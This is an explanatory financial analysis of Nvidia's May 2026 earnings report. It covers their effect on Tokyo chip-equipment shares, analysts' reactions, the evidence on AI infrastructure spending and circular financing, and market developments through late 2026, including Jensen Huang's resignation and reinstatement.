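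The true figure may lie in the upper half of the assumed range. By mid-morning on Thursday, Tokyo Electron, Advantest, Disco, Lasertec and Screen Holdings, which makes cleaning machines, were up a little over 5% on average. That exceeded the US chip index's earlier gain by less than one percentage point.

The leftover part is an upper limit on Nvidia's contribution, since it also includes the effects of the Samsung deal, OpenAI's plans, bargain hunting and chance. A comparison with the broader Japanese market gives a similar limit. The market-adjusted return explained earlier, with the Topix as the index and a β of 1.5, leaves about 3.4 percentage points of Tokyo Electron's gain and 1.9 of Advantest's.

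The second calculation depends on how surprising the $91 billion forecast was: 1.4% measured against the buy-side survey, or 4.8% against the consensus. Assume that orders from Nvidia and its manufacturers rise in proportion to that surprise and stay higher, and that each supplier's value rises in line with its sales. For Advantest, the low figure counts only Nvidia's 20.2% of sales, and the high figure adds TSMC's 11.1% as if all of it were for Nvidia:

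low: 20.2% × 1.4% ≈ 0.3%

high: 31.3% × 4.8% ≈ 1.5%

For Tokyo Electron, the only available figure is the weaker estimate that AI equipment makes up about 40% of sales. If all of those sales depended on Nvidia, the range would be 0.6% to 1.9%.

| | Tokyo Electron | Advantest |
|---|---|---|
| Gain on 21 May | 5.9% | 4.4% |
| Predicted by the rise in US chip shares | 2.3 to 4.5 points | 2.3 to 4.5 points |
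| Left for Nvidia and all other causes | 1.4 to 3.6 points | 0 to 2.1 points |
| Justified by Nvidia's forecast | 0.6 to 1.9 points | 0.3 to 1.5 points |
| Nvidia's likely share of the gain | 10% to 32% | 6% to 34% |

Nvidia's true share could fall outside the figures in the bottom row. If Nvidia accounted for all of the gains that the US chip rally did not explain, its share would be about 60% for Tokyo Electron and half for Advantest. If investors had expected the $91.5 billion that Jefferies described, the forecast would not have lifted the stocks, and Nvidia's share would be zero or slightly negative.

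Even with the highest exposures above, investors would have had to raise their long-term forecast of AI-related orders by about 14% for Nvidia to account for the entire gain in either share. Nothing in the report supports a change that large, especially since Nvidia's own shareholders reacted by selling.

The proportional rule is a simplification, because companies buy testers mainly when their output grows. In the earlier example of a manufacturer with 100 testers, output 1.4% higher than planned would raise the first year's purchases from 20 testers to about 21.7, an increase of over 8%. But most of that increase would happen only once, and a share price reflects many years of profit. Investors would have had reason to pay much more for Advantest only if Nvidia's report convinced them that rapid growth would last longer, and the report's forecast covered only one quarter.

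Both calculations also assume that Wednesday's rise in US chip shares had nothing to do with Nvidia, but some investors may have bought those shares because they expected Nvidia to report good results that evening. If such buying explained a quarter of the chip index's gain, it would add between 0.6 and 1.1 percentage points to Nvidia's contribution for each Japanese company. However, investors who expected good news from Nvidia would most likely have bought Nvidia itself, which lagged well behind other chip shares on Wednesday.

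## What analysts took the results to say about AI infrastructure spending

Most analysts took Nvidia's May results as a sign that companies would keep spending more on AI infrastructure, and at least 18 of them raised their price targets. A few doubted that the spending would last into 2027 and 2028, and some objected that Nvidia was helping its customers pay. The results were good evidence of how much those customers were spending in the spring of 2026, but much weaker evidence of when the spending might fall, mainly because Nvidia was selling almost everything it could make.

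### Why investors treat Nvidia as a barometer

Almost every large data center uses Nvidia's chips, which is why CNA called its results a barometer of the AI market's health. Analysts expected Nvidia to bring in more than a third of all semiconductor revenue in 2026, The Straits Times reported. A company that large can hardly grow by 85% a year unless spending on AI is growing quickly too.

The hyperscalers' own accounts are harder to use for this purpose because the total capital spending they publish includes land, buildings and equipment with no connection to AI.

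A rough calculation shows how much of their money reaches Nvidia. The four largest hyperscalers spent $130.6 billion in the first three months of 2026. Nvidia's sales to its "hyperscale" customers, in a quarter that ended about four weeks later, were $37.9 billion:

$37.9 billion ÷ $130.6 billion ≈ 29%

The true share is probably a little lower, because Nvidia's hyperscale group includes more than four companies. It could be much higher. Sherwood News (2026) reported that in March, Vivek Arya of Bank of America estimated that a one-gigawatt data center cost about $40 billion and that Nvidia could compete for $20 billion to $30 billion of that. But hyperscalers also buy ordinary servers and design their own AI chips.

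### Price targets after the report

Malik (2026), in *Nvidia Stock Underperformance 'One Of The Mysteries Of The Universe'*, listed 17 firms that had raised their price targets for Nvidia by the early hours of 22 May. Stacy Rasgon of Bernstein, whom Kawa quoted, brings the total to 18. The median target in Malik's list rose from $275 to $300. The table shows ten of the changes.

| Firm and analyst | Old target | New target | Increase |
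|---|---|---|---|
| Baird | $300 | $500 | 67% |
| Benchmark | $250 | $335 | 34% |
| Deutsche Bank | $220 | $255 | 16% |
| Goldman Sachs (James Schneider) | $250 | $285 | 14% |
| Needham (Quinn Bolton) | $240 | $270 | 13% |
| Bank of America (Vivek Arya) | $320 | $350 | 9% |
| JPMorgan (Harlan Sur) | $265 | $280 | 6% |
| Bernstein (Stacy Rasgon) | $300 | $315 | 5% |
| UBS (Timothy Arcuri) | $275 | $280 | 2% |
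| Morgan Stanley (Joseph Moore) | $285 | $288 | 1% |

Morgan Stanley raised its target the least. *Nvidia still ‘top pick’ after Q1 results beat* (Evans, 2026) reports that Nvidia was still the bank's top pick among chip companies and that the bank said the results had gone "straight down the fairway". Moore had apparently expected a quarter much like this one, so he had little reason to change his target.

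Arya's target shows how much these figures depend on later years. He raised his profit estimates by 9% for fiscal 2027 and 15% for fiscal 2028, to $9.09 and $13.27 per share, according to the Miami Herald's *Bank of America resets Nvidia stock price target after earnings*. He then valued the shares at 26 times his estimate for calendar 2027, which is nearly the same period as fiscal 2028:

26 × $13.27 ≈ $345

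Arya counts Nvidia's cash separately, which brings the total close to $350. If 2027 profit were 20% lower, the same method would give about $276, and investors would probably also pay a lower multiple. A price target for Nvidia is therefore largely a forecast of AI spending in 2027. Arya also raised his 2028 profit estimate by a larger percentage than his price target, so he seems to have cut the multiple slightly, from nearly 28.

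Ratings were even less informative, since 59 of the 62 analysts who covered Nvidia recommended buying the shares, two were neutral and one recommended selling. Investors were more cautious, paying about 22 times expected profit for Nvidia, compared with 32 times for Amazon and 31 times for Alphabet, although Nvidia was growing much faster than either. A low multiple on a fast-growing company usually means investors doubt the growth will last. Huang told CNBC that the weak share price was a mystery and that people would eventually recognize Nvidia's position.

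Much of the analysts' enthusiasm was about a new product rather than the spending cycle. Nvidia had begun selling its Vera central processing unit (CPU) as a standalone product. CPUs are general-purpose processors, and AI agents need them to run tools such as web browsers. Rasgon thought Nvidia could become the "CPU king", and Benchmark's analysts stressed that $20 billion of Vera sales would come on top of Nvidia's $1 trillion estimate for its main chips.

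That $20 billion may be too high for separately sold CPUs. Huang said on the call that it covered only those. But the Miami Herald's *Bank of America raises confidence in Nvidia* describes a note in which the bank's analysts, after meeting Nvidia's managers in June, split the $20 billion evenly between separately sold CPUs and CPUs paired with accelerators. If the analysts were right, only about $10 billion was additional.

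Kathleen Brooks of the broker XTB was gloomier, suggesting that the $80 billion buyback meant Nvidia might be running out of investment ideas. There is little evidence for this in the accounts, which show that research and development spending was 58% higher than a year earlier and that Nvidia was also investing heavily in other companies.

### The case that spending would keep growing

The hyperscalers' spending plans were the best evidence for continued growth. CNA put their AI spending for 2026 at more than $700 billion, up from around $400 billion in 2025, and The Straits Times put it at roughly $725 billion. If the four largest account for all of the $725 billion, they still had about $594 billion to spend after March, or an average of $198 billion a quarter. That is about 50% more than they spent in the first quarter. Companies can cut such plans, but in May these pointed to rising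 orders for the rest of the year.

In Nvidia's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Huang told Ben Reitzes of Melius Research that Nvidia "should be growing faster than hyperscale CapEx." He pointed to the half of Nvidia's data center revenue that came from customers other than the hyperscalers. The claim mattered because, according to Deutsche Bank, investors had long seen the hyperscalers' spending as a limit on Nvidia's growth.

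Nvidia (2026) reported sales to the two groups separately for the first time in May. The table gives them in billions of dollars.

| Quarter ended | April 2025 | January 2026 | April 2026 | Growth in three months | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscale | 17.6 | 33.8 | 37.9 | 12% | 115% |
| AI clouds, industrial and enterprise | 21.5 | 28.5 | 37.4 | 31% | 74% |

The other customers provided more than two-thirds of the latest quarter's growth in data center sales. But over the year, the hyperscalers' purchases grew faster, and the other customers' share of data center revenue fell from 55% to 50%. (Kawa wrote that hyperscale sales were growing by 74% and the others by 11%, which does not match Nvidia's figures over either period.) The yearly comparison slightly understates one group's growth, because the April 2025 quarter included $4.6 billion of sales to China that Nvidia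 did not repeat, and Nvidia did not say which group they belonged to. Even so, Huang's claim that the other customers would grow faster rested on one quarter.

The two groups are also less separate than their names suggest, because AI developers rent chips from both. Huang confirmed to Rasgon that the second group includes the "neoclouds", companies such as CoreWeave that rent out AI chips. Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said Anthropic would expand through CoreWeave and through two hyperscalers, Amazon and Microsoft. If Anthropic or OpenAI ran short of money, Nvidia's sales to both groups would suffer.

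Kress also said Nvidia had "full confidence" in $1 trillion of revenue from its Blackwell and Rubin chips from 2025 through 2027. Blackwell was the generation then on sale, and Rubin was due to follow in the second half of 2026. The company's total revenue from February 2025 to April 2026 was about $298 billion. Even if every dollar counted toward the trillion, about $702 billion would be left for the following 20 months:

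$702 billion ÷ 20 months × 3 ≈ $105 billion a quarter

The required average is somewhat higher, because some of the $298 billion came from older chips and PC products. That average is close to the $102 billion a quarter that analysts already expected for the second half of the fiscal year. The $1 trillion figure therefore mostly meant that Nvidia expected this pace to continue through 2027.

Asked what could push sales above $1 trillion, Huang named a larger share of the leading AI models, Vera, and a specialized chip for answering queries quickly. Kawa noticed that Huang left out the smaller data center customers he had just praised, and concluded that they would probably become important in 2028 or later.

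### Doubts about 2027 and about customers' own chips

Jacob Bourne's question, whether the buildout would last into 2027 and 2028, is difficult to answer from the May results. The optimists' own numbers point to slower growth. Kress said analysts expected the hyperscalers to spend more than $1 trillion in 2027. From $725 billion, that would be an increase of about 38%, compared with roughly 80% in 2026. (Huang said on the same call that they were already at $1 trillion "this year". He may have misspoken or been counting more companies.)

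Nvidia replied that computing power now earns money. Huang said that companies without it would not have the revenue, and pointed to the rapid growth of Anthropic and OpenAI. Kress added that the price of renting an H100, an older Nvidia chip, had risen 20% since January, and that customers were still making a profit on chips they had fully written off. This is decent evidence that customers were using what they had bought, but it doesn't show whether AI companies' revenue will grow fast enough to pay for data centers that do not exist yet. Nvidia did not publish a growth forecast for fiscal 2028 until August, when it predicted a 70% increase in sales (Fortune, 2026).

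Customers' own chips could reduce Nvidia's revenue even if AI spending doesn't fall. Google had announced that it would sell its AI chips to outside customers, according to I/O Fund's *Google’s Q1*. In *Nvidia Climbing the Wall of Worries*, MBI Deep Dives estimates that Nvidia accounts for about 40% of the computing capacity OpenAI has committed to and about 20% of Anthropic's, and expects OpenAI to rely more on other suppliers over time.

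Huang was more optimistic about Anthropic. He said Nvidia had supplied it with almost nothing until recently, so even a fifth of Anthropic's business would be a gain. He also argued that most customers outside the hyperscalers want to buy a complete system rather than design one. Arya agreed and called Nvidia's position with these customers a near-monopoly. That term may be too strong, because Google has decided to sell to outside customers.

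*NVIDIA CFO Just Confirmed Vera Rubin for Q3* (Asuncion, 2026) reported a technical answer that Kress gave at a conference in June. A company that designs its own chip fixes what the chip can do when it sends the design to be manufactured. Nvidia's chips are more flexible, and its engineers keep improving the software, so customers can adapt the chips as AI models change. This is an advantage while models are changing quickly, but it would matter less to a hyperscaler that runs the same few models for hundreds of millions of people.

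Arya estimated in March that Nvidia could lose $20 billion to $30 billion in sales if a customer filled a one-gigawatt data center with other chips, while total AI spending stayed about the same. Someone using Nvidia's sales to gauge AI spending would then wrongly infer a downturn.

### Supply commitments and cloud agreements

By April, Nvidia had committed to buy $119 billion of components, manufacturing and capacity from its suppliers, up from $95.2 billion three months earlier. Its total supply, which also includes inventory, was $145 billion, though CNA described the $119 billion as Nvidia's supply.

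In its quarterly report, Nvidia (2026) said it would pay $95 billion of the commitments by the end of January 2027. What it sold in the April quarter had cost it about $20 billion, which would come to $61 billion over three quarters, so it was preparing for much higher sales. Bank of America's analysts saw the commitments, which had reached $124 billion by June, as a sign of strong demand.

Nvidia's supply commitments are a sign of what its managers expected. If customers cancel or delay their orders, Nvidia may still have to pay its suppliers, and it warned investors that this risk had grown along with the commitments. The H20 charge a year earlier covered excess stock and purchase obligations of this kind. Some of the agreements let Nvidia cancel or reschedule before it places a firm order, though, and it had good reason to reserve supplies because it had more orders than it could fill.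 By August the commitments had reached $279 billion, according to GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings*.

Nvidia had also agreed to buy $30 billion of cloud services over several years from companies that use its chips. Jay Goldberg of Seaport Research Partners, who had a rare sell rating on the shares and a $140 price target, objected to these agreements in December 2025, when they totaled $26 billion. Asianet Newsable reported that he saw them as "backstops" that work like a rebate, because Nvidia sells chips to a cloud company and promises to pay for any capacity the company cannot rent out. He called the accounting opaque but did not claim that Nvidia had done anything wrong.

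At least one agreement fits his description. Sacra's *Nvidia backstop fuels CoreWeave expansion* describes a September 2025 order, initially worth $6.3 billion, that gives Nvidia access to any capacity CoreWeave can't sell to others. A cloud company with that protection can keep buying chips for longer after its own customers lose interest, which would delay the drop in Nvidia's revenue.

Nvidia said it would use the cloud services mainly for its own research and development. That is believable, since its research spending on computing and infrastructure had more than doubled in a year. Both accounts can be true if Nvidia's researchers use whatever capacity the cloud companies cannot sell. The amounts are also modest compared with Nvidia's forecast quarterly revenue of $91 billion. It expected to pay $6 billion in the last nine months of the fiscal year, or about $2 billion a quarter.

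### Investments in possible customers

Nvidia's investments are larger and have grown faster. In December, Goldberg counted about $6 billion of Nvidia investments in private companies during 2025. Nvidia invested $18.6 billion in the April 2026 quarter alone. It had also promised another $27 billion, most of which it expected to pay by January, and had guaranteed up to $3.5 billion of its partners' building rent.

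Suppose Nvidia invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends $6 billion of it on cloud computing, and the cloud company then uses $4 billion to buy Nvidia's chips. Nvidia reports $4 billion of revenue, but its $10 billion investment does not count as an expense because it received shares in return. The sale is genuine, but it depended on Nvidia's money and might not happen again without it. Fortune (2025) pointed out that such deals can make demand look stronger than it is, and that similar arrangements worsened losses when earlier technology bubbles burst.

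Nobody outside Nvidia can calculate how much revenue came back this way. The $18.6 billion equals 23% of the April quarter's revenue, which is a generous upper limit for one quarter's investments. Some of the money went to companies that do not buy chips, and the rest will pay for salaries, buildings and rival products over several years. Fortune judged the share of revenue to be relatively small in 2025, but Nvidia was investing much less then.

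Nvidia answered its critics in a memo to Wall Street analysts in late 2025. It said its investments were a small fraction of revenue and that AI start-ups raised most of their money from others, according to The American Bazaar. The investor Michael Burry, one of the critics, replied that he was not comparing Nvidia to Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting fraud. "It is clearly Cisco," he wrote. Cisco sold networking equipment during the internet boom of the late 1990s, and its sales were real but fell when customers stopped building. The Cisco comparison is more useful for judging the AI cycle because Nvidia's sales could fall if customers had bought too much, even if its accounts were honest.

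Fortune (2026) reported that in August, after Nvidia offered up to $105 billion of credit support for an OpenAI data center, Kress acknowledged that some people would call Nvidia's help circular but said the company saw it differently.

Nvidia's investments in other companies also affect its profit. The Straits Times reported a profit of $58.3 billion, up 211%, which included $15.9 billion of mostly unrealized gains on those investments. Adjusted profit, which excludes the gains, rose 139% to $45.5 billion. Part of the headline profit therefore came from rising prices for technology companies, so using it to justify those prices would be circular.

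### What a strong quarter can and cannot rule out

After Nvidia's November 2025 results, Huang complained to employees that people would take a bad quarter as evidence of an AI bubble and a great one as proof that Nvidia was fueling it. Strong sales in the spring of 2026 could not show whether there was a bubble, because Nvidia would report them whether the boom was going to last for years or end in 2027.

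Some invented probabilities make this clearer. Suppose an investor sees a 30% chance that AI spending will fall in 2027. The investor also thinks that a strong May report is 98% likely if spending will hold up and 90% likely if it will fall. After a strong report, the chance of a fall becomes:

(0.30 × 0.90) ÷ (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.98) ≈ 28%

The good news has moved the estimate by only two percentage points, whereas a weak report would have raised it to about 68%. Good results from Nvidia are therefore only slightly reassuring, while weak ones would be a strong warning.

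The forecast adds little because it covers a single quarter that was already under way, and many of that quarter's sales came from decisions customers had made months earlier. Nvidia's accounts contain almost nothing about later years. Revenue still to come from contracts longer than one year was $2.6 billion, and customers had paid only about $0.3 billion in advance. Kress said Nvidia already had purchase orders for Rubin, but the $1 trillion was the company's own estimate, and customers could still cancel or delay their orders.

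A shortage makes Nvidia's sales an even slower indicator of demand. When customers want more than a company can make, its revenue depends on its production, so demand can fall a long way before the sales figures show it. Huang expected supplies to be short for the whole life of the combined Vera and Rubin system. The hypothetical company in this table adds capacity every quarter and fills its backlog as quickly as it can.

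| Quarter | New orders | Production capacity | Revenue | Unfilled orders at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 2 | 140 | 110 | 110 | 80 |
| 3 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 80 |
| 4 | 100 | 130 | 130 | 50 |
| 5 | 80 | 140 | 130 | 0 |
| 6 | 80 | 150 | 80 | 0 |

New orders fall by a third between the first and fourth quarters while revenue rises by 30%. Revenue then stays flat for one quarter before dropping by 38%. Real customers would probably cancel some unfilled orders once they needed less, so revenue could fall sooner. If they cancelled all 80 at the start of the fourth quarter, revenue would immediately drop from 120 to 100.

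Nvidia's last three forecasts rose in equal steps of $13 billion, as one would expect if the company faced this kind of limit and was adding production at a steady pace. Three numbers do not prove it, and customers' demand could have grown in equal steps too.

The small number of buyers is another reason for caution. The share of revenue from direct customers large enough for Nvidia to list rose in a year from 30% (two customers) to 54% (three). Some direct customers build servers for several cloud companies, so those three may not have made all the buying decisions. But Nvidia said that some of the companies that buy through others may each account for 10% or more of revenue. It also estimated that one "AI research and deployment company" had contributed a meaningful amount of revenue by renting from Nvidia's customers. This is probably OpenAI, which describes itself in those words. *Is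 Nvidia's Lone Bear Vindicated?* (Shanthi M, 2025) quoted Goldberg as saying in November, "It's like four or five companies are holding the whole thing up."

With so few buyers, one company's decision can look like a change in the whole industry. If a customer responsible for 10% of revenue halved its orders, Nvidia would lose about $4.5 billion a quarter. That is roughly the margin by which it usually exceeds its own forecast, so a smaller beat than usual could be an early sign of trouble or mean nothing. During a shortage, other customers would probably buy those chips, leaving revenue unchanged.

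### Where a turn would show first

A slowdown would probably show up in Nvidia's inventory and payment times before its revenue, and neither showed any sign of one in the May results. If customers started refusing deliveries, finished chips would pile up. In the April quarter, stocks of finished goods grew by 5% while sales grew by 20%, which suggests that Nvidia was shipping products about as fast as it could complete them. Customers short of cash would pay more slowly. The average time to collect payment fell from 51 days to 45, though Kress attributed that to timing and expected it to return to the mid-50s.

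Indicators from outside Nvidia should turn before Nvidia's sales do, because those sales come near the end of a chain of decisions. This reasoning is based on how the money moves and is untested, since the AI boom has not yet gone through a full downturn.

The price of renting AI chips is probably the fastest of these indicators. It changes daily and can fall as soon as cloud companies have idle machines, before anyone cancels an order. The 20% rise in H100 rents was therefore better evidence of demand in May than Nvidia's revenue. But a shortage of new chips also pushes up rents on old ones, and Kress chose examples that suited Nvidia.

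The hyperscalers' spending plans extend further into the future than Nvidia's guidance, and investors had them weeks before Nvidia reported. A hyperscaler that cut its plan for the following year would signal lower orders while Nvidia was still reporting record results. Cloud companies also publish their backlog, the value of services that customers have agreed to buy but not yet received. Google Cloud's was $460 billion in the spring, according to I/O Fund, and the whole industry's had reached $2.5 trillion by November, according to AlphaSense's *NVIDIA Corp Earnings*. A large backlog is reassuring only if the customers can pay. Google was committing $40 billion to Anthropic, an AI developer that rents computing power from it, so the backlog involves some of the same circularity.

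Credit may be the weak point for smaller companies. Nvidia warned that customers with less capital could struggle to finance large projects and so delay or reduce their purchases. Goldberg argued in November that demand was getting harder to pay for. Higher borrowing costs for neoclouds, or a failed fundraising round at a large AI developer, would be a more direct sign of financing trouble than Nvidia's quarterly results.

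Orders for chip-making and testing machines may also fall before Nvidia's sales do, because a manufacturer needs fewer new machines as soon as its output grows more slowly, as in the earlier example of the 100 testers. But orders could also fall because manufacturers had finished a round of expansion, so a drop would be an early warning with a high risk of false alarms.

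## How the forecast and the May readings fared from June to December 2026

Nvidia's revenue for the July quarter was $96.2 billion, 5.7% more than it had forecast in May, and its shares reached a record in early October. By 4 December the shares were 37% below their 21 May close, although sales had kept growing. Investors had begun to doubt that customers could keep paying for so much AI hardware, and in November the conduct of Nvidia's chief executive gave them another reason to sell.

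### Tokyo's record in June

Japanese shares kept rising for about a month after Nvidia's May report. The Nikkei 225 passed 70,000 for the first time in June and peaked at 72,831.73 on 22 June, according to IBTimes AU's *Nikkei Crashes 6% Into Bear Market* (2026). That was 22% above its close on the eve of the report. At almost the same time, Nvidia's shares were about 6% lower than before the report. If investors in Tokyo were still responding to the $91 billion forecast, they interpreted it very differently from Nvidia's own shareholders.

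Chip shares sold off in late June and Tokyo shares fell for two days in July, but Advantest still raised its profit forecast over the summer. It had already forecast sales growth of about 26% in April, so the higher profit forecast suggests that business was going better than planned. That was more useful to Advantest shareholders than an inference from Nvidia's revenue.

### The July quarter against the May forecast

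Nvidia published its results on 26 August and gave revenue of $96.221 billion for the three months to 26 July.

| Measure of expectations | Amount ($ billion) | Revenue compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's forecast in May | 91.0 | +5.7% |
| Top of Nvidia's forecast range | 92.8 | +3.7% |
| Consensus just before the report | 92.2 | +4.4% |
| Nvidia's forecast plus its usual 4.7% margin | 95.3 | +1.0% |
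| Highest analyst's estimate in May | 96 | +0.2% |

Nvidia's forecast plus its usual beat predicted revenue far better than the consensus did. The $96 billion that one analyst had expected in May was almost exactly right, which suggests the analyst was estimating revenue rather than the forecast.

The rest of the May forecast was accurate too. Adjusted gross margin was 75.0%, as Nvidia had predicted. Adjusted operating profit was $64.0 billion, compared with the roughly $60 billion that the forecast implied. Net profit rose only 2% from the previous quarter, because gains on Nvidia's investments in other companies halved to $7.8 billion. Without those gains, net profit rose 18%.

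### Why the shares rose in August

Nvidia's shares slipped at first on 26 August, then rose more than 5% in after-hours trading while executives spoke to analysts, Fortune reported. They gained about 6.8% on 27 August. The gain ended a run of four falls and was the largest after an earnings report since May 2024.

| | May report | August report |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for the next quarter | $91.0 billion | $108.0 billion |
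| Increase over the previous forecast | $13 billion | $17 billion |
| Forecast compared with revenue just reported | +11.5% | +12.2% |
| Forecast gross margin | 75% | 74% |
| Growth forecast for fiscal 2028 | none | 70% |
| Share price before the report ÷ annualized profit | 30 | 25 or less |
| Shares the next day | −1.8% | +6.8% |

The growth forecast for fiscal 2028, the year to January 2028, probably did most to lift the shares. Analysts had expected growth of 44%. If they left their estimates for fiscal 2027 unchanged, moving from 44% to 70% would raise expected revenue for fiscal 2028 by:

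1.70 ÷ 1.44 − 1 ≈ 18%

It also addressed Jacob Bourne's doubt about 2027 and 2028, on which the May report had offered almost nothing new.

The timing also fits the view that the fiscal 2028 forecast lifted the shares. Nvidia's press release contained the revenue and the $108 billion forecast but no forecast for fiscal 2028, and the shares dipped on the first news before rising during the call. The 6.8% gain was still much less than 18%, so investors must have already expected more than 44% growth, doubted Nvidia's forecast, or decided to pay less for each dollar of profit.

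The shares were also cheaper than in May. Their record close, on 6 October, was $239.24, so they cannot have closed above that on 27 August. Taking off the 6.8% gain puts the price before the August report at no more than about $224, almost exactly where it had been before the May report. Adjusted profit had meanwhile risen from $1.87 to $2.22 per share. Multiplying each quarter's profit by four gives:

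May: $223.47 ÷ (4 × $1.87) ≈ 30

August: at most $224 ÷ (4 × $2.22) ≈ 25

In August, investors were paying at least a sixth less for each dollar of current profit. A good report is less likely to disappoint investors when the share price reflects less optimism, though a low price does not make shares rise on a particular day.

August's rise would have exceeded 6.5%, the top of the range that options had implied in May, so ordinary variation is a much weaker explanation than it was in May.

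### Slower payments from customers

By the end of July, Nvidia was taking longer to collect payment from its customers, which should be a warning sign of a downturn. Customers owed it $63.1 billion, $22.3 billion more than three months earlier. Dividing that by the quarter's revenue and multiplying by 91 days gives an average collection time of about 60 days, compared with 45 in April. Colette Kress had expected a return to the mid-50s, so only part of the increase was a surprise.

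The balance sheet doesn't show whether customers were short of cash or Nvidia shipped many of its products late in the quarter, before payment was due. Shipping late in the quarter is common when a company is growing this fast.

The effect on cash was large either way. Nvidia's operations generated $24.1 billion in cash in the July quarter, less than half the $50.3 billion of the quarter before. The company returned about $26 billion to shareholders and raised $24.9 billion of new debt. It also announced plans with six financial firms, including Apollo, BlackRock and Goldman Sachs, to bring more than $500 billion of outside money into AI infrastructure over time. The plans would spread the cost of the boom among more investors, but they were also a sign of how much financing it now needed.

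### Doubts about AI spending in October and early November

The trouble began with CoreWeave, an Nvidia customer that rents out AI chips. On 15 October the Nikkei fell 4.9% after media reports about distressed debt at the company. *Japan's Nikkei slumps 5 percent as tech stocks hammered by AI*, in The Standard, also attributed the fall to high US inflation, which made investors expect higher interest rates. CoreWeave's shares had dropped more than 15%, even though its chief executive told employees that its order backlog was large enough to cover its debts.

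TSMC reported record earnings the same day, late in the Tokyo session, but they did not support the market. Investors were worried about how customers would pay for AI hardware, which a supplier's record sales could not show. Credit had looked like the weak point for smaller companies in May, and it was the first thing to frighten investors in the autumn.

A week later, on 22 October, the Nikkei fell 2.65% as investors questioned whether the big technology companies would keep up their spending in 2027, according to IBTimes AU's *Nikkei Sinks More Than 2% as Tokyo Electron Leads Chip Rout*. Lam Research, a US competitor of Tokyo Electron, had beaten forecasts for the latest quarter but disappointed investors with its outlook. Kazuyoshi Saito of Iwai Cosmo Securities was also concerned that equipment makers might get fewer orders from China, where customers had bought machines early because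 they feared tighter regulations. China had provided about a third of Tokyo Electron's sales in the year to March.

The Nikkei's largest fall came on 6 November, after Democrats won the US midterm elections and investors began to expect tighter regulation of AI. The index lost 5.96% and closed more than 20% below its June peak. The day before, Advantest and Tokyo Electron had dragged it down 1.8%, even though 161 of its 225 members rose and the broader Topix gained 1.2%. A few companies had also driven the index's rise in May.

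| Date | Main concern in news reports | Nikkei 225 | Advantest | Tokyo Electron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 October | CoreWeave's debt; US inflation | −4.9% | −15% | −7.8% |
| 5 November | Chip shares | −1.8% | −14.7% | −9.4% |
| 6 November | US regulation; returns on AI spending | −5.96% | −12.2% | −7.3% |
| 20 November | AI financing; valuations; Nvidia's leadership | −5.06% | −10.3% | −7.1% |

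On every one of these days, both companies lost more than they had gained on 21 May.

### Huang's resignation and the November results

Nvidia's board opened an independent investigation into Jensen Huang on 8 November, after news outlets reported two extramarital relationships, one of them with a businesswoman whom US intelligence officials reportedly suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence. The board said it had no reason to believe company secrets or national security had been compromised. Beebom's *NVIDIA President Jensen Huang Resigns, Board Names Interim CEO* (2026) reports that Huang resigned on 12 November after 33 years at the company and that Kress became interim chief executive. Huang later said he did not believe he had given the woman confidential information or that she was a spy.

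On 13 November, four days before Nvidia published its results, its shares were already 32% below their October record, at about $163. That price is calculated from the 20 November close of $125.53, which followed a fall of nearly 23% in a week.

The results for the quarter to 25 October were better than those of May or August by the usual measures. Revenue was $115.8 billion, 7.3% above Nvidia's forecast and 6.4% above the consensus of about $108.9 billion reported in Fakti.bg's *Nvidia Doubled Its Revenue to $115.8 Billion*. The shares rose about 4% in after-hours trading on 17 November, but by Friday they had lost that gain and much more.

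Nvidia forecast revenue of $130 billion for the quarter to January, plus or minus 3%. This was above analysts' expectations and 12% more than it had just reported, but most of that increase comes from the extra week in the January quarter:

October quarter: $115.8 billion ÷ 13 ≈ $8.9 billion a week

January quarter: $130 billion ÷ 14 ≈ $9.3 billion a week

The forecast therefore implied growth of only about 4% in weekly sales. Nvidia also expected its gross margin to fall from 74.8% to between 71% and 72%, as Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) reported. At the middle of that range, weekly gross profit would be roughly flat, at $6.6 billion compared with $6.7 billion. The actual figures will probably be better than forecast, as they usually are, but this was the first large drop in Nvidia's forecast for gross margin, a key measure of pressure on prices.

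The margin could have dropped without customers forcing Nvidia's prices down, since expensive memory would also reduce it. Nvidia's commitments to suppliers had reached $390 billion, up from $279 billion in July, mainly because of multi-year agreements to buy memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). The start of a new product might also have reduced the margin. The combined Vera and Rubin system brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments.

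The new figures can also be used to test Huang's claim in May that Nvidia should grow faster than hyperscalers' capital spending because it has other data center customers.

| Data center customers | April quarter ($ billion) | October quarter ($ billion) | Growth in six months | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscale | 37.9 | 60.1 | 59% | 71% |
| AI clouds, industrial and enterprise | 37.4 | 47.5 | 27% | 195% |

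Over a year, the other customers' purchases grew much faster than the hyperscalers', as he had suggested. But in the six months after he spoke, the hyperscalers' purchases grew more than twice as fast as the other customers'. Nvidia became more dependent on hyperscalers, whose share of data center revenue rose from 50% to 56%.

### From the sell-off of 20 November to the rebound

The Nikkei lost 3,007.56 points on Friday 20 November, its fifth-largest fall in points on record, and closed at 56,436.65, its lowest since April. IBTimes AU's *Nikkei 225 Plunges 5% in Fifth-Biggest Point Drop Ever* attributed the selling mainly to doubts about how companies were financing AI and to high share prices. It also mentioned Nvidia's leadership and a short seller's report on AMD. Anthropic's stock market listing had raised $81.3 billion, which may have left investors with less to spend on other AI shares.

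Advantest took about 602 points off the Nikkei, SoftBank 414 and Tokyo Electron 319, together 44% of the fall. Without them, the index would still have lost about 2.8%. More than 90% of the shares in the exchange's top section fell, so this sell-off was much broader than the May rally had been.

SoftBank had contributed more than any other company to that rally, but by the close on 20 November it had lost about half its value. This is a rough estimate based on how many of the index's points SoftBank accounted for, a measure that works even if the company has split its shares. On 21 May, a 19.85% rise in SoftBank's shares added just over 800 points to the index, so the company accounted for about 4,800 points at that day's close. The same calculation gives about 2,400 points at the close on 20 November. Changes in the index's membership could distort the comparison slightly.

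On 17 November, Nvidia's board said it did not intend to bring Huang back. Six days later it voted unanimously to do so, while the investigation continued. Beebom's *Jensen Huang Returns as NVIDIA CEO in Surprise U-Turn* (2026) reports that the board had consulted senior US officials and was confident his return posed no national security risk. President Trump, who had publicly urged the board to reinstate Huang, said he had secured a deal with it.

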